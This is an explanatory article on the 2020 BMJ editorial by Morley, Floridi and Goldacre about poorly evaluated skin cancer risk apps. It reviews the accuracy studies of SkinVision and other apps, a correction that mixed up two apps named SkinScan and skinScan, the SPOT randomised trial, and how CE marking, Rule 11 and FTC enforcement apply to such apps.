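# Jessica Morley, Luciano Floridi and Ben Goldacre on skin cancer risk apps

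## What the 2020 editorial argued

Jessica Morley, Luciano Floridi and Ben Goldacre published the editorial *The poor performance of apps assessing skin cancer risk* in the BMJ, a British medical journal, on 10 February 2020. They argue that skin cancer apps of doubtful accuracy reached the public because nobody had evaluated or regulated them properly. The editorial accompanied a systematic review, a study that gathers and grades the existing research on a question. In that review, *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) collected the published tests of such apps and concluded that people could not rely on them to detect every skin cancer.

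A risk assessment app is a smartphone app whose algorithm sorts a photograph of a skin lesion, such as a mole, into a risk level and advises the user what to do. SkinVision, one of the two apps then on sale in the UK, advised users with a low risk result to watch for changes and those with a high risk result to see a doctor as soon as possible. These apps give a result immediately, whereas some other skin apps forward the photograph to a professional. A wrong low risk result could delay diagnosis, which matters most with melanoma. Melanoma makes up about 4% of skin cancers but accounts for up to 75% of deaths from them, according to Freeman and colleagues, and as many as 91–95% of patients survive five years if doctors find it early.

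Sensitivity is the share of cancerous lesions that an app flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it leaves unflagged. Judging an app takes both measures, since an app that flagged every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. To calculate either, researchers need a reference standard, a method whose results they treat as correct. They usually use histology, the laboratory examination of removed tissue, but some studies use an expert's advice instead. A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the European rules that apply to it.

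All three authors worked at the University of Oxford. Goldacre directed the DataLab, a group in the university's primary care department, and Morley was its policy lead. Floridi was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at the Oxford Internet Institute.

### The argument

Morley and colleagues begin with technology companies' claims, which had made headlines over the previous year, that their AI products could outperform clinicians at diagnosing breast cancer, brain tumours and diabetic retinopathy (damage to the eye caused by diabetes). They write that these claims had influenced policy makers and that AI had become a key component of national health strategies in England, the United States and China. They cite no source for the influence on policy makers. The papers they cite for the headlines are about breast screening, imaging during brain surgery and retinal disease, and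 so concern tools for professionals rather than apps that worried people download at home.

Morley, Floridi and Goldacre connect the two through trust. They write that trust in AI applications "heavily relies on the myth of the objective and omniscient algorithm", while the systems for producing evidence and acting on it have not yet met the new challenges that AI brings. They add that those systems may also have failed on the basics. Their example is the skin apps, which raise the old question of whether anyone has tested a product properly before the public gets it.

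Morley, Floridi and Goldacre draw on the review by Freeman and colleagues, which found nine studies of six named apps. The apps lacked good evidence of accuracy, even though the studies' methods had probably made them look more accurate than they were. Different apps sometimes gave conflicting advice about the same lesion, and their advice often disagreed with histology.

The editorial is selective about SkinVision. Morley and colleagues report only that the app did poorly when researchers checked it against expert recommendations. Freeman and colleagues also reported a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% from a study that relied partly on histology. They regard histology with follow-up as the more reliable standard, because a comparison with expert advice shows only whether the app and a dermatologist agree. A two-page commentary has to leave things out, but a reader who had only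 the editorial would think SkinVision's record was worse, or at least simpler, than it was.

SkinVision and the other app on sale in the UK, TeleSkin's skinScan, both carried a CE mark as class I devices, the European class for low-risk products such as plasters and reading glasses. Morley and colleagues expect consumers to read this "official approval" as a sign that somebody has assessed the apps as effective and safe. This is plausible, though they offer no survey or experiment on how consumers read the mark. Jonathan Deeks, who co-led the review, described the mark similarly in a statement that The Hospitalist printed: "We rely on the CE mark as a sign of quality". If anything, "official approval" overstates what the mark meant, because a manufacturer could put it on a class I device without necessarily facing an independent inspection.

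Morley and colleagues reject the idea that an app is as harmless as a plaster, and they list who could suffer from a bad one:

- Patients and the public risk psychological harm from health anxiety, or "cyberchondria", and physical harm from misdiagnosis or overdiagnosis (the detection of disease that would never have troubled the person).
- Clinicians risk a heavier workload, and changes to their ethical or legal responsibilities around triage, referral, diagnosis and treatment.
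- The health system risks spending resources in the wrong places, and digital technology in general could lose credibility.

Morley, Floridi and Goldacre inferred these risks, and no one had counted the resulting harms. Freeman and colleagues shared the worry about false reassurance but could not evaluate it, because the studies did not include people who had stayed away from a doctor after an app's low risk result. The burden on clinicians is easier to derive from the accuracy figures. At a specificity of 78%, an app flags roughly one in five harmless lesions, and some of the people warned will book an appointment.

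The last part of the editorial, headed "Doing better", opens by asking what counts as good evidence for a health app, who should generate, validate and appraise that evidence, and how anyone should monitor software that changes with every update. Morley, Floridi and Goldacre think society must settle these questions collectively. They want regulators to tell the public plainly which products have not been evaluated. They do not treat regulation as sufficient, and also propose "softer" governance through policies, standards and guidance for buyers, and a change of culture in which developers open their data and code to outside scrutiny.

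### The kind of text it is, and the correction

The editorial runs to two pages, including references, and is labelled "Commissioned; not peer reviewed". This is normal for BMJ editorials, which the journal describes in its guidance for authors, *Article types and preparation*, as usually commissioned pieces of 800 words, evidence based but journalistic in style, for an international general medical audience. Morley and colleagues collected no data themselves and relied on Freeman and colleagues for facts about the apps' accuracy.

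*Medical journals and industry ties* (Chew, Brizzell and colleagues, 2014) announced that from 2015 the BMJ would begin to restrict editorials and clinical education articles to authors without financial ties to industry, meaning companies producing drugs, devices or tests and others with an interest in the topic. For the 2020 editorial, Morley declared two interests. She had recently worked for NHSX, then the body in charge of digital, data and technology policy in the National Health Service, and in the previous 12 months she had received a research grant from the Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre for digital technology. The declaration states that neither organisation took part in the writing, and it lists no interests for Floridi or Goldacre. Neither of Morley's interests is a stake in an app, but the NHSX post is relevant because the editorial makes public bodies in the NHS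 partly responsible for repairing the market, and she had just left one.

The editorial's reliance on the review soon caused a problem. In the review's original abstract, Freeman and colleagues reported that an app called SkinScan had detected none of the five melanomas in a single study of 15 lesions. They mistook this app for TeleSkin's skinScan, whose name differs only by one capital letter. It was a predecessor of SkinVision, which Chadwick and colleagues had tested in 2014, and was unrelated to TeleSkin's product.

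On 25 February 2020 the BMJ published a correction to both the editorial and the review under the review's title, *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (2020). In the editorial, the journal changed one sentence, the second under "Misleading regulation", to say that Freeman and colleagues found no peer reviewed, published studies of the TeleSkin app. In the review, it reassigned the 15 lesions to SkinVision, whose total in the abstract rose from two studies and 252 lesions to three studies and 267 lesions.

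The difference is considerable for TeleSkin, whose app went from having failed a test to having no published test. A missing study is not evidence that an app works badly. Porter reported in *Skin cancer detection apps ‘cannot be relied on’ for an accurate diagnosis* that the reviewers apologised to the company and said they had since learned of an unpublished study of skinScan, which they would try to add.

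The difference matters little to the editorial's argument. The editorial's complaint was that a product could carry the CE mark without good public evidence behind it, and an app with no published study is a clearer example of that than an app with one tiny, bad result. The findings on conflicting advice and the list of harms did not depend on which company owned SkinScan. TeleSkin's chief executive, Zeljko Ratkaj, told Porter that he "totally" agreed on the need for stricter regulation, but objected that the cost and effort of certification can be an impossible obstacle for a young company.

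The mistake still appears in some places despite the correction. Four days after publication, Digital Health's *Skin cancer apps ‘cannot be relied upon for accurate results’, study finds* (2020) summarised the editorial and stated that SkinScan, "currently available in the UK", had missed every melanoma. The Hospitalist reported the same finding, and PubMed, the main index of medical papers, carries the review's original abstract. The 0% figure for TeleSkin's app comes from the uncorrected version.

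### Whether apps can beat clinicians

Summing up the review, Morley and colleagues write that there is little evidence that current AI apps "can beat clinicians" at assessing the risk of a skin lesion, "at least not in a verifiable or reproducible form". The BMJ repeated the line almost word for word in its press release, *Current regulations do not provide adequate protection to the public, warn experts*.

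The line responds to a claim that people were making. Five months earlier, Digital Health's *App’s skin cancer detection capability ‘well above that of GPs’* (2019) had reported a new study in which SkinVision reached a sensitivity of 95.1%, against about 60% for a general practitioner. SkinVision used the same comparison to describe itself. But the 60% was the company's own figure for GPs, not the result of GPs assessing the lesions in the study, and Digital Health gave no specificity. Without the specificity, nobody can tell whether the app was better than a GP or only flagged more lesions as suspicious.

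Freeman and colleagues, however, included in their review any study that compared an app's assessments with a reference standard, whether or not a clinician had judged the same lesions. In three of the nine studies, the reference standard was itself an expert's recommendation. An app cannot outperform the clinician in such a study, because every disagreement counts as the app's mistake. The lack of evidence that apps outperform clinicians therefore partly reflects how researchers designed the tests, and the review's headline results cannot support the stronger claim that clinicians do better.

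In one of the underlying studies, *Accuracy of a smartphone application using fractal image analysis of pigmented moles* (2014), Maier, Kulichova and colleagues compared the original version of SkinVision with two dermatologists on lesions that surgeons were about to remove. The dermatologists recorded their diagnoses independently, and the researchers checked these and the app's results against histology. For melanoma, the app had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 83%, while the dermatologists had 88% and 97%. Because the dermatologists did better on both measures, greater caution on one side doesn't explain the difference. Thissen, Udrea and colleagues, who produced SkinVision's figures of 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity, also called the app "less accurate than the dermatologist's clinical eye" in *mHealth App for Risk Assessment of Pigmented and Nonpigmented Skin Lesions* (2017).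 Andreea Udrea, an author of both papers, was a researcher at SkinVision by 2019, so bias against the app is an unlikely explanation.

A third study in the review, by Wolf and colleagues, gives weaker support. They tested four apps, one of which sent its images to a dermatologist, on pictures of 60 melanomas and 128 benign lesions. That app was the most sensitive and the automated ones were the least sensitive, according to HealthDay's *Accuracy of Smartphone Apps for Melanoma Risk Is Variable*. As with SkinVision's claim about GPs, sensitivity alone is not enough to settle the question.

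The editorial's sentence therefore holds. Morley, Floridi and Goldacre could have written a firmer one by citing these comparisons directly, but it would also have had to be narrower. The clinicians in Maier's study were dermatologists, who examined the lesions both by eye and with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Thissen and colleagues thought the app might still help professionals with less practice at telling harmless lesions from malignant ones. Neither study compared the app with a GP, which was the comparison SkinVision had advertised.

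## How the apps' accuracy was tested

Freeman and colleagues searched for studies up to April 2019, read 80 of them in full and kept nine. They rejected six because the developers had built an app without testing it on a separate set of images, and an algorithm usually performs better on the images used to develop it. Six of the nine studies, with 725 lesions, checked the apps against histology, although some of them used a doctor's diagnosis instead for part of their lesions. The other three, with 407 lesions, used an expert's recommendation. The studies covered the six named apps and a few others whose names the researchers withheld.

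The reviewers also described their ideal study. Researchers would recruit people who resemble the app's real users and let them photograph the lesions that worry them on their own phones. Histology would determine the diagnosis of every removed lesion, and doctors would follow up the rest. The results would include the photographs that the app could not read. None of the nine studies did all this, and users did not take the photographs in any of them.

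### How the methods inflated accuracy

Clinicians chose the lesions in five of the nine studies, and patients or visitors chose them in only two. Seven studies included only pigmented or mole-like lesions, which the apps are more likely to recognise. Wolf and colleagues also left out lesions that were difficult to diagnose. But someone using an app at home may photograph a wart, a scar or one of the 2–8% of melanomas that lack pigment.

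Researchers took the photographs in seven studies and used archived clinical pictures in the other two. In three studies they allowed themselves between five and ten attempts at a usable image. Real users work with whatever phone and light they have, so their pictures are probably worse and the apps' results less accurate.

In six of the nine studies, researchers left lesions out of the accuracy calculation when the app returned no result. The worst case was *Geautomatiseerde analyse van huidkanker-app onbetrouwbaar* (2018), in which Chung, van der Sande and colleagues tested SkinVision on visitors to a Dutch skin cancer day. The app could not assess 90 of the 199 lesions (45%). Among the remaining 109, it rated as high risk six of the nine that experts judged malignant or premalignant (abnormal in a way that can turn into cancer), a sensitivity of 67%. A person whose cancer the app cannot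 assess also gets no warning, and counting such cases as misses could only lower the figure.

Maier and colleagues took at least three images of each lesion and also excluded lesions for which the app's answers conflicted too much. Unreadable images and conflicting answers together removed 51 of their 195 lesions. The test therefore left out some cases in which a user would get different answers about the same mole and still have to decide what to do.

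In five studies, the researchers did not confirm every diagnosis by histology or follow-up. Thissen and colleagues, for example, had histology for only 38% of the lesions in their test set. If the app and the dermatologist both miss a melanoma, such a study records the lesion as harmless and counts the app's error as a correct result.

Nobody can calculate the combined effect of these flaws, and choosing lesions in a clinic does not inflate every measure of accuracy. The harmless lesions that surgeons remove tend to be those that look most like cancer, so an app may raise more false alarms on them than on ordinary moles. Freeman and colleagues expected the apps to do worse in everyday use. It is reasonable to expect lower sensitivity, but lower specificity is less certain.

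### SkinVision's results

SkinVision had the highest estimates of accuracy in the review, but they come from two sets of lesions and several versions of the app. Maier's set had 144 pigmented lesions, including 26 melanomas. Thissen's had 108 pigmented and non-pigmented lesions, including 35 that were malignant or premalignant. Thissen and colleagues tested a revised version of the app on both sets. On their own set, they also tried including answers from a short questionnaire about the lesion's features and symptoms. The figures below count only a high risk result as an alarm.

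| Lesions | What the app had to detect | Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 pigmented | Melanoma | Original | 73% | 83% |
| 144 pigmented | Melanoma | Revised | 88% | 79% |
| 108 mixed | Malignant or premalignant lesions | Original | 26% | 75% |
| 108 mixed | Malignant or premalignant lesions | Revised | 71% | 56% |
| 108 mixed | Malignant or premalignant lesions | Revised, with questionnaire | 80% | 78% |

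The review's abstract gives the 80% and 78%, but its worked example uses the 88% and 79%. Only three of the 108 mixed lesions were melanomas, so the 80% mostly measures how well the app detects other skin cancers and precancerous growths. That figure also depends on the questionnaire. Using the photograph alone, the revised app raised false alarms on 44% of the harmless lesions in that set.

The 88% figure is for melanoma, but it is based on 26 cases, and its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 70% to 98%. Thissen and colleagues also obtained it using lesions that Maier's group had already used to test the original app, which made it a weaker test than one on new lesions.

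### From accuracy to false alarms

Freeman and colleagues imagine 1,000 adults, 30 of whom have a melanoma, using an app with 88% sensitivity and 79% specificity. The app flags about 26 of the 30 melanomas and misses about four. It also wrongly flags about 204 of the 970 people without melanoma. Of the roughly 230 people with a high risk result, 26 have a melanoma, or about one in nine.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

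(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. A prevalence of 3% is high for an app that anyone can download. The second column repeats the calculation with 3 melanomas per 1,000 adults and the same accuracy.

| Per 1,000 adults | 30 melanomas | 3 melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 26.4 | 2.6 |
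| Melanomas missed | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| False alarms | 204 | 209 |
| Alarms that are melanoma | 1 in 9 | 1 in 80 |
| Other results that are melanoma | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,200 |

Nearly everyone is healthy in both cases, so the number of false alarms hardly changes, but there are far fewer melanomas. A reassuring result is also less informative than it looks, because in the second column a person's chance of having a melanoma was only 1 in 333 before they opened the app. The example assumes one lesion per person, but people who photograph several moles have more chances of a false alarm.

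### SkinVision's reply and the 95.1% study

Porter quoted SkinVision's reply to the review, which said that all such apps should undergo research and that the company would continue to support studies of its own. SkinVision also said that it had helped to find over 40,000 cases of skin cancer, and that this proved the benefits outweighed the risks. The figure cannot prove that, because it doesn't show how many cancers the app missed, how many people it alarmed for nothing, or how many of the cancers a doctor would have found anyway.

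The company had better evidence in its 2019 study, with a sensitivity of 95.1%. The specificity, which the news report about GPs had omitted, was 78.3%, about the same as before. The study appeared after the reviewers had finished their search, but Freeman and colleagues discussed it and objected to how its authors had gathered the cases:

- Of the 285 malignant or premalignant lesions, 195 came from the earlier studies by Maier's and Thissen's groups, where experts had photographed clinic patients.
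- The other 90 were melanomas from the app's own users, who had uploaded their histology after both the app and a dermatologist had rated the lesion as a risk. A melanoma that the app had called low risk could not enter this group.
- A dermatologist had judged the 6,000 or so benign lesions from a single online photograph, without histology or follow-up, so some may have been melanomas.

The second objection is the most damaging, because selecting melanomas that one version of an app has already flagged gives the next version an easier test. The narrow confidence interval, 91.9% to 97.3%, reflects the number of lesions and does not account for how they were chosen.

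### Accuracy studies since 2020

In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022), Jahn, Navarini and colleagues tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions at the University Hospital of Basel. All 114 patients were at high risk of melanoma, and about half had previously had one. The app flagged 224 lesions, while the dermatologists considered nine suspicious.

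The study's abstract gives the app's sensitivity as 41.3–83.3%, but the two figures measure different things. Among the 61 lesions with histology, the app found five of the six melanomas (83.3%). The dermatologists also found five, but their specificity was 92.7%, compared with the app's 60%. For the 41.3% figure, Jahn and colleagues compared the app with the combined judgement of the dermatologists and two AI body-scanning systems. By that standard the app missed 44 lesions, only one of which histology confirmed as a melanoma. The lower figure therefore measures disagreement between tools, and the app's false alarms are the more serious finding. Six melanomas are too few to establish the app's sensitivity.

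Sangers and colleagues reported a larger test at several Dutch centres in *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App* (2022). SkinVision paid for it with an unrestricted grant but took no part in the design, analysis or writing. On its web page *Advancing Skin Cancer Detection with Clinical Evidence*, the company lists the result as a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 80.1% on 785 lesions. The 80.1% applies only to the benign control lesions, which had not aroused suspicion. The specificity over all the harmless lesions was 70.4%, so the app must have done worse than that on the harmless lesions that did look suspicious. People tend to open such an app because a spot worries them, so the company's figure is probably too favourable for the app's typical user.

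In 2026 Ghent University Hospital published another test of SkinVision. According to the hospital's registration, *ARTIficial Intelligence-based Smartphone Application for Skin Cancer Detection (ARTIS)*, the aim was to see whether the app could preselect lesions that need urgent medical advice. In its *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent*, SkinVision called the sensitivity of 83% "a solid result". It did not give the specificity but argued that difficult cases in a high-risk clinic can affect it. The company also objected that the researchers had photographed unsuitable areas, such as very hairy skin, and had mainly used one type of phone.

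SkinVision also objected that the data dated from 2021 to 2023 and that it had updated the model several times since. Freeman's group had warned in 2020 that a test of one version might not apply to the next. But this objection would also apply to the favourable results that the company still advertises. SkinVision claims a sensitivity of 91–96% and a specificity of 89% for the current model, but names no study for either figure. Dermatologists now also review every high risk result, so the service no longer relies on the algorithm alone.

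The problem extends beyond SkinVision. Researchers at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago tested ten apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients and published the results on 1 December 2026. None met the accuracy benchmarks for both detecting worrying lesions and ruling out harmless ones, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas.

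### The SPOT trial

Even a perfect accuracy study would not show whether people are better off with an app. SkinVision cites an insurance claims study in which 18,960 users had 32% more claims for malignant or premalignant lesions than 56,880 matched non-users. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reported that the users also had more claims for benign lesions. People who download a skin app may be more worried about their skin, or have more reason to be, and matching cannot fully remove such differences.

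In a randomised trial, researchers assign the app by chance. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, a November 2025 preprint by a Dutch team, reported the first such trial of an AI skin cancer app in the general population. The SPOT trial enrolled 19,009 customers of a non-profit health insurer around Rotterdam in late 2021. Three in five got free access to SkinVision, and the others received usual care. After 12 months, the researchers compared the insurance claims of everyone in the two groups, whether or not they had used the app.

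| Within 12 months | Offered the app | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claims for benign skin lesions | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Mean cost per participant | €63 | €47 |

The difference in skin cancers was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from slightly fewer cancers with the app to 8.5 more per 1,000 people, so the trial did not rule out a useful benefit. Benign claims clearly increased, by about 13 per 1,000 people, and the app group had more surgery. The increase in benign claims is far below the 200 false alarms per 1,000 in the worked example, partly because the trial counted people who were offered the app but never opened it.

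The melanoma rates were 0.26% with the app and 0.31% without it. MDedge reported these figures from a talk at a 2026 cancer congress in Prague by Marlies Wakkee, a dermatologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who led the trial. They amount to about 30 people in one group and 23 in the other, too few to show whether the app helps or harms. But they suggest that 3 melanomas per 1,000 people is a more realistic assumption for such an app than 30 per 1,000.

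Wakkee said the team was "a bit flabbergasted" not to find more cancers in the app group. She attributed this to the volunteers being unusually alert to their skin. The researchers invited about 226,000 people, and those who joined were nearly three times as likely as those who did not respond to have a malignant or premalignant lesion diagnosed. The team also told participants what the trial was about and advised them to see their GP about any lesion that worried them. People in the control group may therefore have found their cancers without an app.

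This is plausible, but it does not explain the extra benign claims or justify offering the app to everyone. Randomisation spread the alert volunteers over both groups, so the comparison is fair for people like them, and they are the people most likely to download a skin app. The researchers conclude in the preprint that a nationwide rollout at the app's current accuracy is not the best strategy, and suggest trying it in groups at higher risk. In the trial's second phase, they follow both groups for longer, but both get the app, so there will be no group without it for comparison.

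SkinVision and the insurer DSW funded the trial, though the researchers initiated and designed it. *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen* (Wakkee, 2025) also discloses an unrestricted SkinVision grant to Wakkee's department. The result was unfavorable to the sponsor, so it is hard to attribute to the sponsor's influence.

The trial does little to resolve the worry about false reassurance. In a pilot study, Wakkee's team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their GP about a lesion whether they would still go after a low risk result. Half said they would stay at home. This would spare doctors some needless visits but delay the diagnosis of any cancer the app had missed. The team is now studying what people actually do.

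### AI in the clinic

The results for AI that clinicians use are better. Many AI systems analyse magnified images from a dermatoscope, which show structures that an ordinary phone photograph does not. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (2026), a meta-analysis in JAMA Dermatology, pooled 11 studies that collected cases prospectively and checked them by histology. For melanoma, AI alone had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.2% for dermatologists.

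These figures do not apply to an app on a customer's phone, because the studies used different images, and a clinician had already decided which lesions deserved a closer look. That preselection is the main reason the meta-analysis rated most of its studies at high risk of bias, much as Freeman's group had done with the app studies. When asked in Prague whether the app might work better for clinicians, Wakkee said they would need more advanced technology than the version in the trial.

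The comparison also depends on the clinician's experience. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reported on a study by Anriot and colleagues in which a modern AI model outperformed less experienced clinicians but did not match the experts.

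## How an unproven app could carry a CE mark

Both apps on sale in the UK in February 2020 had been released lawfully. European rules let manufacturers put the CE mark on this kind of software after assessing it themselves, and Morley and colleagues discuss the result under the heading "Misleading regulation".

### The route in 2020

The rules were in the Medical Device Directive, an EU law of 1993. A company with a skin cancer app to sell took roughly these steps:

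1. It wrote down the app's intended purpose, meaning what the app was for and who should use it.
2. It worked out the app's risk class from that purpose. The classes were I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high).
3. It compiled technical documents, including an evaluation of the clinical evidence, and satisfied itself that the app met the Directive's "essential requirements" for safety and performance.
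4. It signed a declaration of conformity, registered with a national authority and added the CE mark.

For a device in class IIa or above, a notified body had to assess the company's work before the last step. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them commercial, that governments designate for this job. Skin cancer apps were in class I, so they could carry the mark without this assessment, as Freeman and colleagues explain. (They wrongly give the UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, or MHRA, as an example of a notified body.) The Directive did require evidence, but the manufacturer decided whether its own evidence was good enough.

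The "official approval" in the editorial was thus at most a registration with a national authority, and no official had assessed whether the app could recognise a melanoma. Consumers could easily believe otherwise, because few people downloading an app are likely to know how CE marks differ. If a notified body has assessed a device, the body's four-digit number appears next to the letters CE, whereas a class I device has only the letters.

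Apps shared a class with plasters and reading glasses because, under the Directive, a device's class depended mainly on whether it entered the body, how long it stayed there and whether it delivered energy. An app that analyses a photograph does none of these things, so it fell into the lowest class by default. But an app does harm indirectly, through the decision someone makes after reading the result. A person with a melanoma who gets a low risk result has no way of noticing the mistake, whereas someone wearing a bad plaster can usually see that it has come off or irritated the skin.

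The companies' advertising also fits badly with the lowest class. According to Freeman and colleagues, one of the two apps on sale promised to "detect skin cancer at an early stage" and the other aimed at "catching melanoma at an earlier stage". If an app does help people catch a deadly cancer early, its mistakes matter far more than those of a plaster. The apps' disclaimers described the results as only a guide that could not replace medical advice, which the reviewers saw as an attempt to evade responsibility.

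### American enforcement

No skin cancer risk app had authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2020. Freeman and colleagues considered the American process stricter because the FDA took into account what could happen to a patient if an app did not work as intended.

A second American agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), polices advertising. In February 2015 the FTC announced cases against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and entered information about it, and the app gave one of three risk levels for melanoma, from low to high. The agency accused the marketers of deceiving customers, because they lacked adequate evidence for their claims that the apps could judge this risk correctly, even at an early stage. According to the FTC's notice of the final order, the agency also accused MelApp's owner, Health Discovery Corporation,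 of claiming that the app's accuracy was scientifically proven.

Health Discovery Corporation settled for $17,963, the price of about 9,000 downloads at $1.99 each. Kristi Kimball, who developed Mole Detective, and her company settled for $3,930. Both settlements prohibited further claims to detect melanoma unless reliable scientific evidence supported them, which the FTC specified as human clinical testing of the device.

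Avrom Lasarow and his British company, L Health, who took over marketing Mole Detective in August 2012, did not settle at first. A court entered a default judgment against L Health in May 2015. Lasarow then accepted similar restrictions and a judgment of $58,623.42, which the FTC agreed to suspend because he could not pay. The commissioners approved the actions four to one, with Maureen Ohlhausen dissenting.

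Freeman and colleagues call these payments fines, but the 2015 settlements made the companies give up money, a remedy called disgorgement. The burden of proof was a more important difference from Europe, because the FTC had to show only that the marketers had no adequate basis for their claims, not that the apps missed melanomas. Still, it acted about four years after MelApp went on sale and three years after Mole Detective did. Both apps had reached the app stores without FDA authorisation, so the stricter US system had not kept them out either.

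### Rule 11 and the long transition

The EU had already agreed on a replacement for the Directive when the editorial appeared. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has a classification rule for software, Rule 11, under which the class depends on what could follow from a decision based on the software's output:

| Software that informs diagnosis or treatment, where the decision could cause | Class |
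|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration of health | III |
| Serious deterioration of health, or surgery | IIb |
| Neither of these | IIa |

Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa or IIb, and only the remaining software is in class I. Rule 11 takes account of harm caused by bad information, so it corrects the fault that Morley and colleagues identified. The editorial does not mention the Regulation, which was due to apply three months later. Freeman and colleagues do mention it, and they expected it to put apps in higher classes and require notified bodies to inspect them.

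SkinVision has since made this move, describing its app in a press release of 16 March 2026 as a certified class IIa device under the Regulation (SkinVision, 2026). Read literally, Rule 11 could put such an app in a higher class, because a missed melanoma can kill and a false alarm can lead to surgery. In practice, regulators also consider how much the app's output contributes to the decision. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, uses a grid that ranks software by the seriousness of the illness and the role of the software. Software that only informs a decision ranks below software that makes a diagnosis.

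In 2020 Porter quoted SkinVision as offering "a complete skin cancer detection service". In the 2026 press release, the company says that the app gives an "informational indication" that a spot may need a professional's attention and "does not diagnose skin cancer". The newer description fits class IIa better, although a user who sees a low risk result may not notice much difference.

Other class I apps had years to comply. Skin Analytics, a British company that sells skin cancer AI to health services, wrote in its *Response* to the review that the bodies responsible for assessments lacked the resources to handle the new work, so the EU let software like its own remain in class I until 2024. Legislators also postponed the whole Regulation by a year, to May 2021, during the pandemic. In 2023 they extended the transition again. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, it now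 ends on 31 December 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class and certain conditions.

For class I devices that need a notified body for the first time, the deadline is the end of 2028. An app whose manufacturer signed its declaration before May 2021 could therefore stay on sale under the old class for almost nine years after the editorial. To qualify, the manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and may not significantly change the app's design or purpose in the meantime. The limit on changes is awkward for software that companies update often, and it gives companies that want to improve their algorithm a reason to seek certification sooner.

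### The EU's plan to loosen the rules

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, dated 16 December 2025, would amend the Regulation, including Rule 11, before the transition is over. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical software in class I and has drawn heavy criticism.

Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie (2025) expected some software to move to a lower class. A device that dropped to class I would benefit mainly by no longer needing a notified body. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* called the changes modest and concluded that almost all medical software would remain in class IIa or above.

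The Commission's stated aims give some idea of how skin cancer apps would be classed. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, an official named Al Khayat said the Commission wanted to match the class to the clinical risk, follow the international regulators' grid and avoid high classes for software with limited impact on patients. She conceded that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words". It would be hard to argue that an app that sorts possible melanomas has limited impact. But the exact wording matters, because a manufacturer could describe its app as purely informational to argue for a lower class.

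The European Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned the same day that fewer independent checks, together with exemptions from the AI Act (the EU's general law on AI), could create new risks for patients. Its members include companies that would lose business because they sell such checks, but Freeman and colleagues made the same point about patients when discussing class I. The member states' governments must also agree before the revision becomes law.

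### Great Britain after Brexit

The UK left the EU before the new Regulation applied, so Great Britain never adopted Rule 11. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* confirms that AI devices there come under the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the old European directives. Great Britain also still accepts CE marks, until 2028 or 2030 depending on the type of device, according to the law firm Reed Smith. For British users, the protection the editorial called for therefore depended for years on whether a company also wanted to sell in the EU under the new rules.

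The MHRA has long intended to change this. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* describes plans to move such devices up from class I. The agency began with new requirements for monitoring products after they go on sale, which took effect in June 2025. The MHRA (2025) said they would help it identify safety and performance problems quickly. Pre-market rules were to follow in 2026, according to the MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations*.

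The agency published a draft of those rules on 8 May 2026. In its *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026), Hill Dickinson expected them to bring British regulation closer to the EU's, with stronger requirements for evidence and new classification rules that could move some devices to another class. Ten days later, the Health Service Journal reported that regulatory leaders were worried about the classification of software in particular. In its summary of the article, Patient Safety Learning (2026) mentioned the possibility of self-certification "in the same category as a walking stick". This complaint closely resembles the editorial's remark about plasters six years earlier.

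The MHRA also plans to rely on approvals from the United States, Canada and Australia for certain products, including software. An FDA decision about a skin app could therefore make the app easier to sell in Britain.

### SkinVision's American trial

SkinVision is now seeking such a decision. In the March 2026 press release, it announced a pivotal trial with Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit American hospital group. A pivotal trial is the main study a company submits to support its application. The FDA requires this trial, which will evaluate the app's performance and intended use and is supposed to validate the technology in the American population.

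The FDA still seems to want clinical evidence before a skin cancer risk app goes on sale, even from a company that already has a European certificate and says it has over three million users. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from the agency's remit, but not software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

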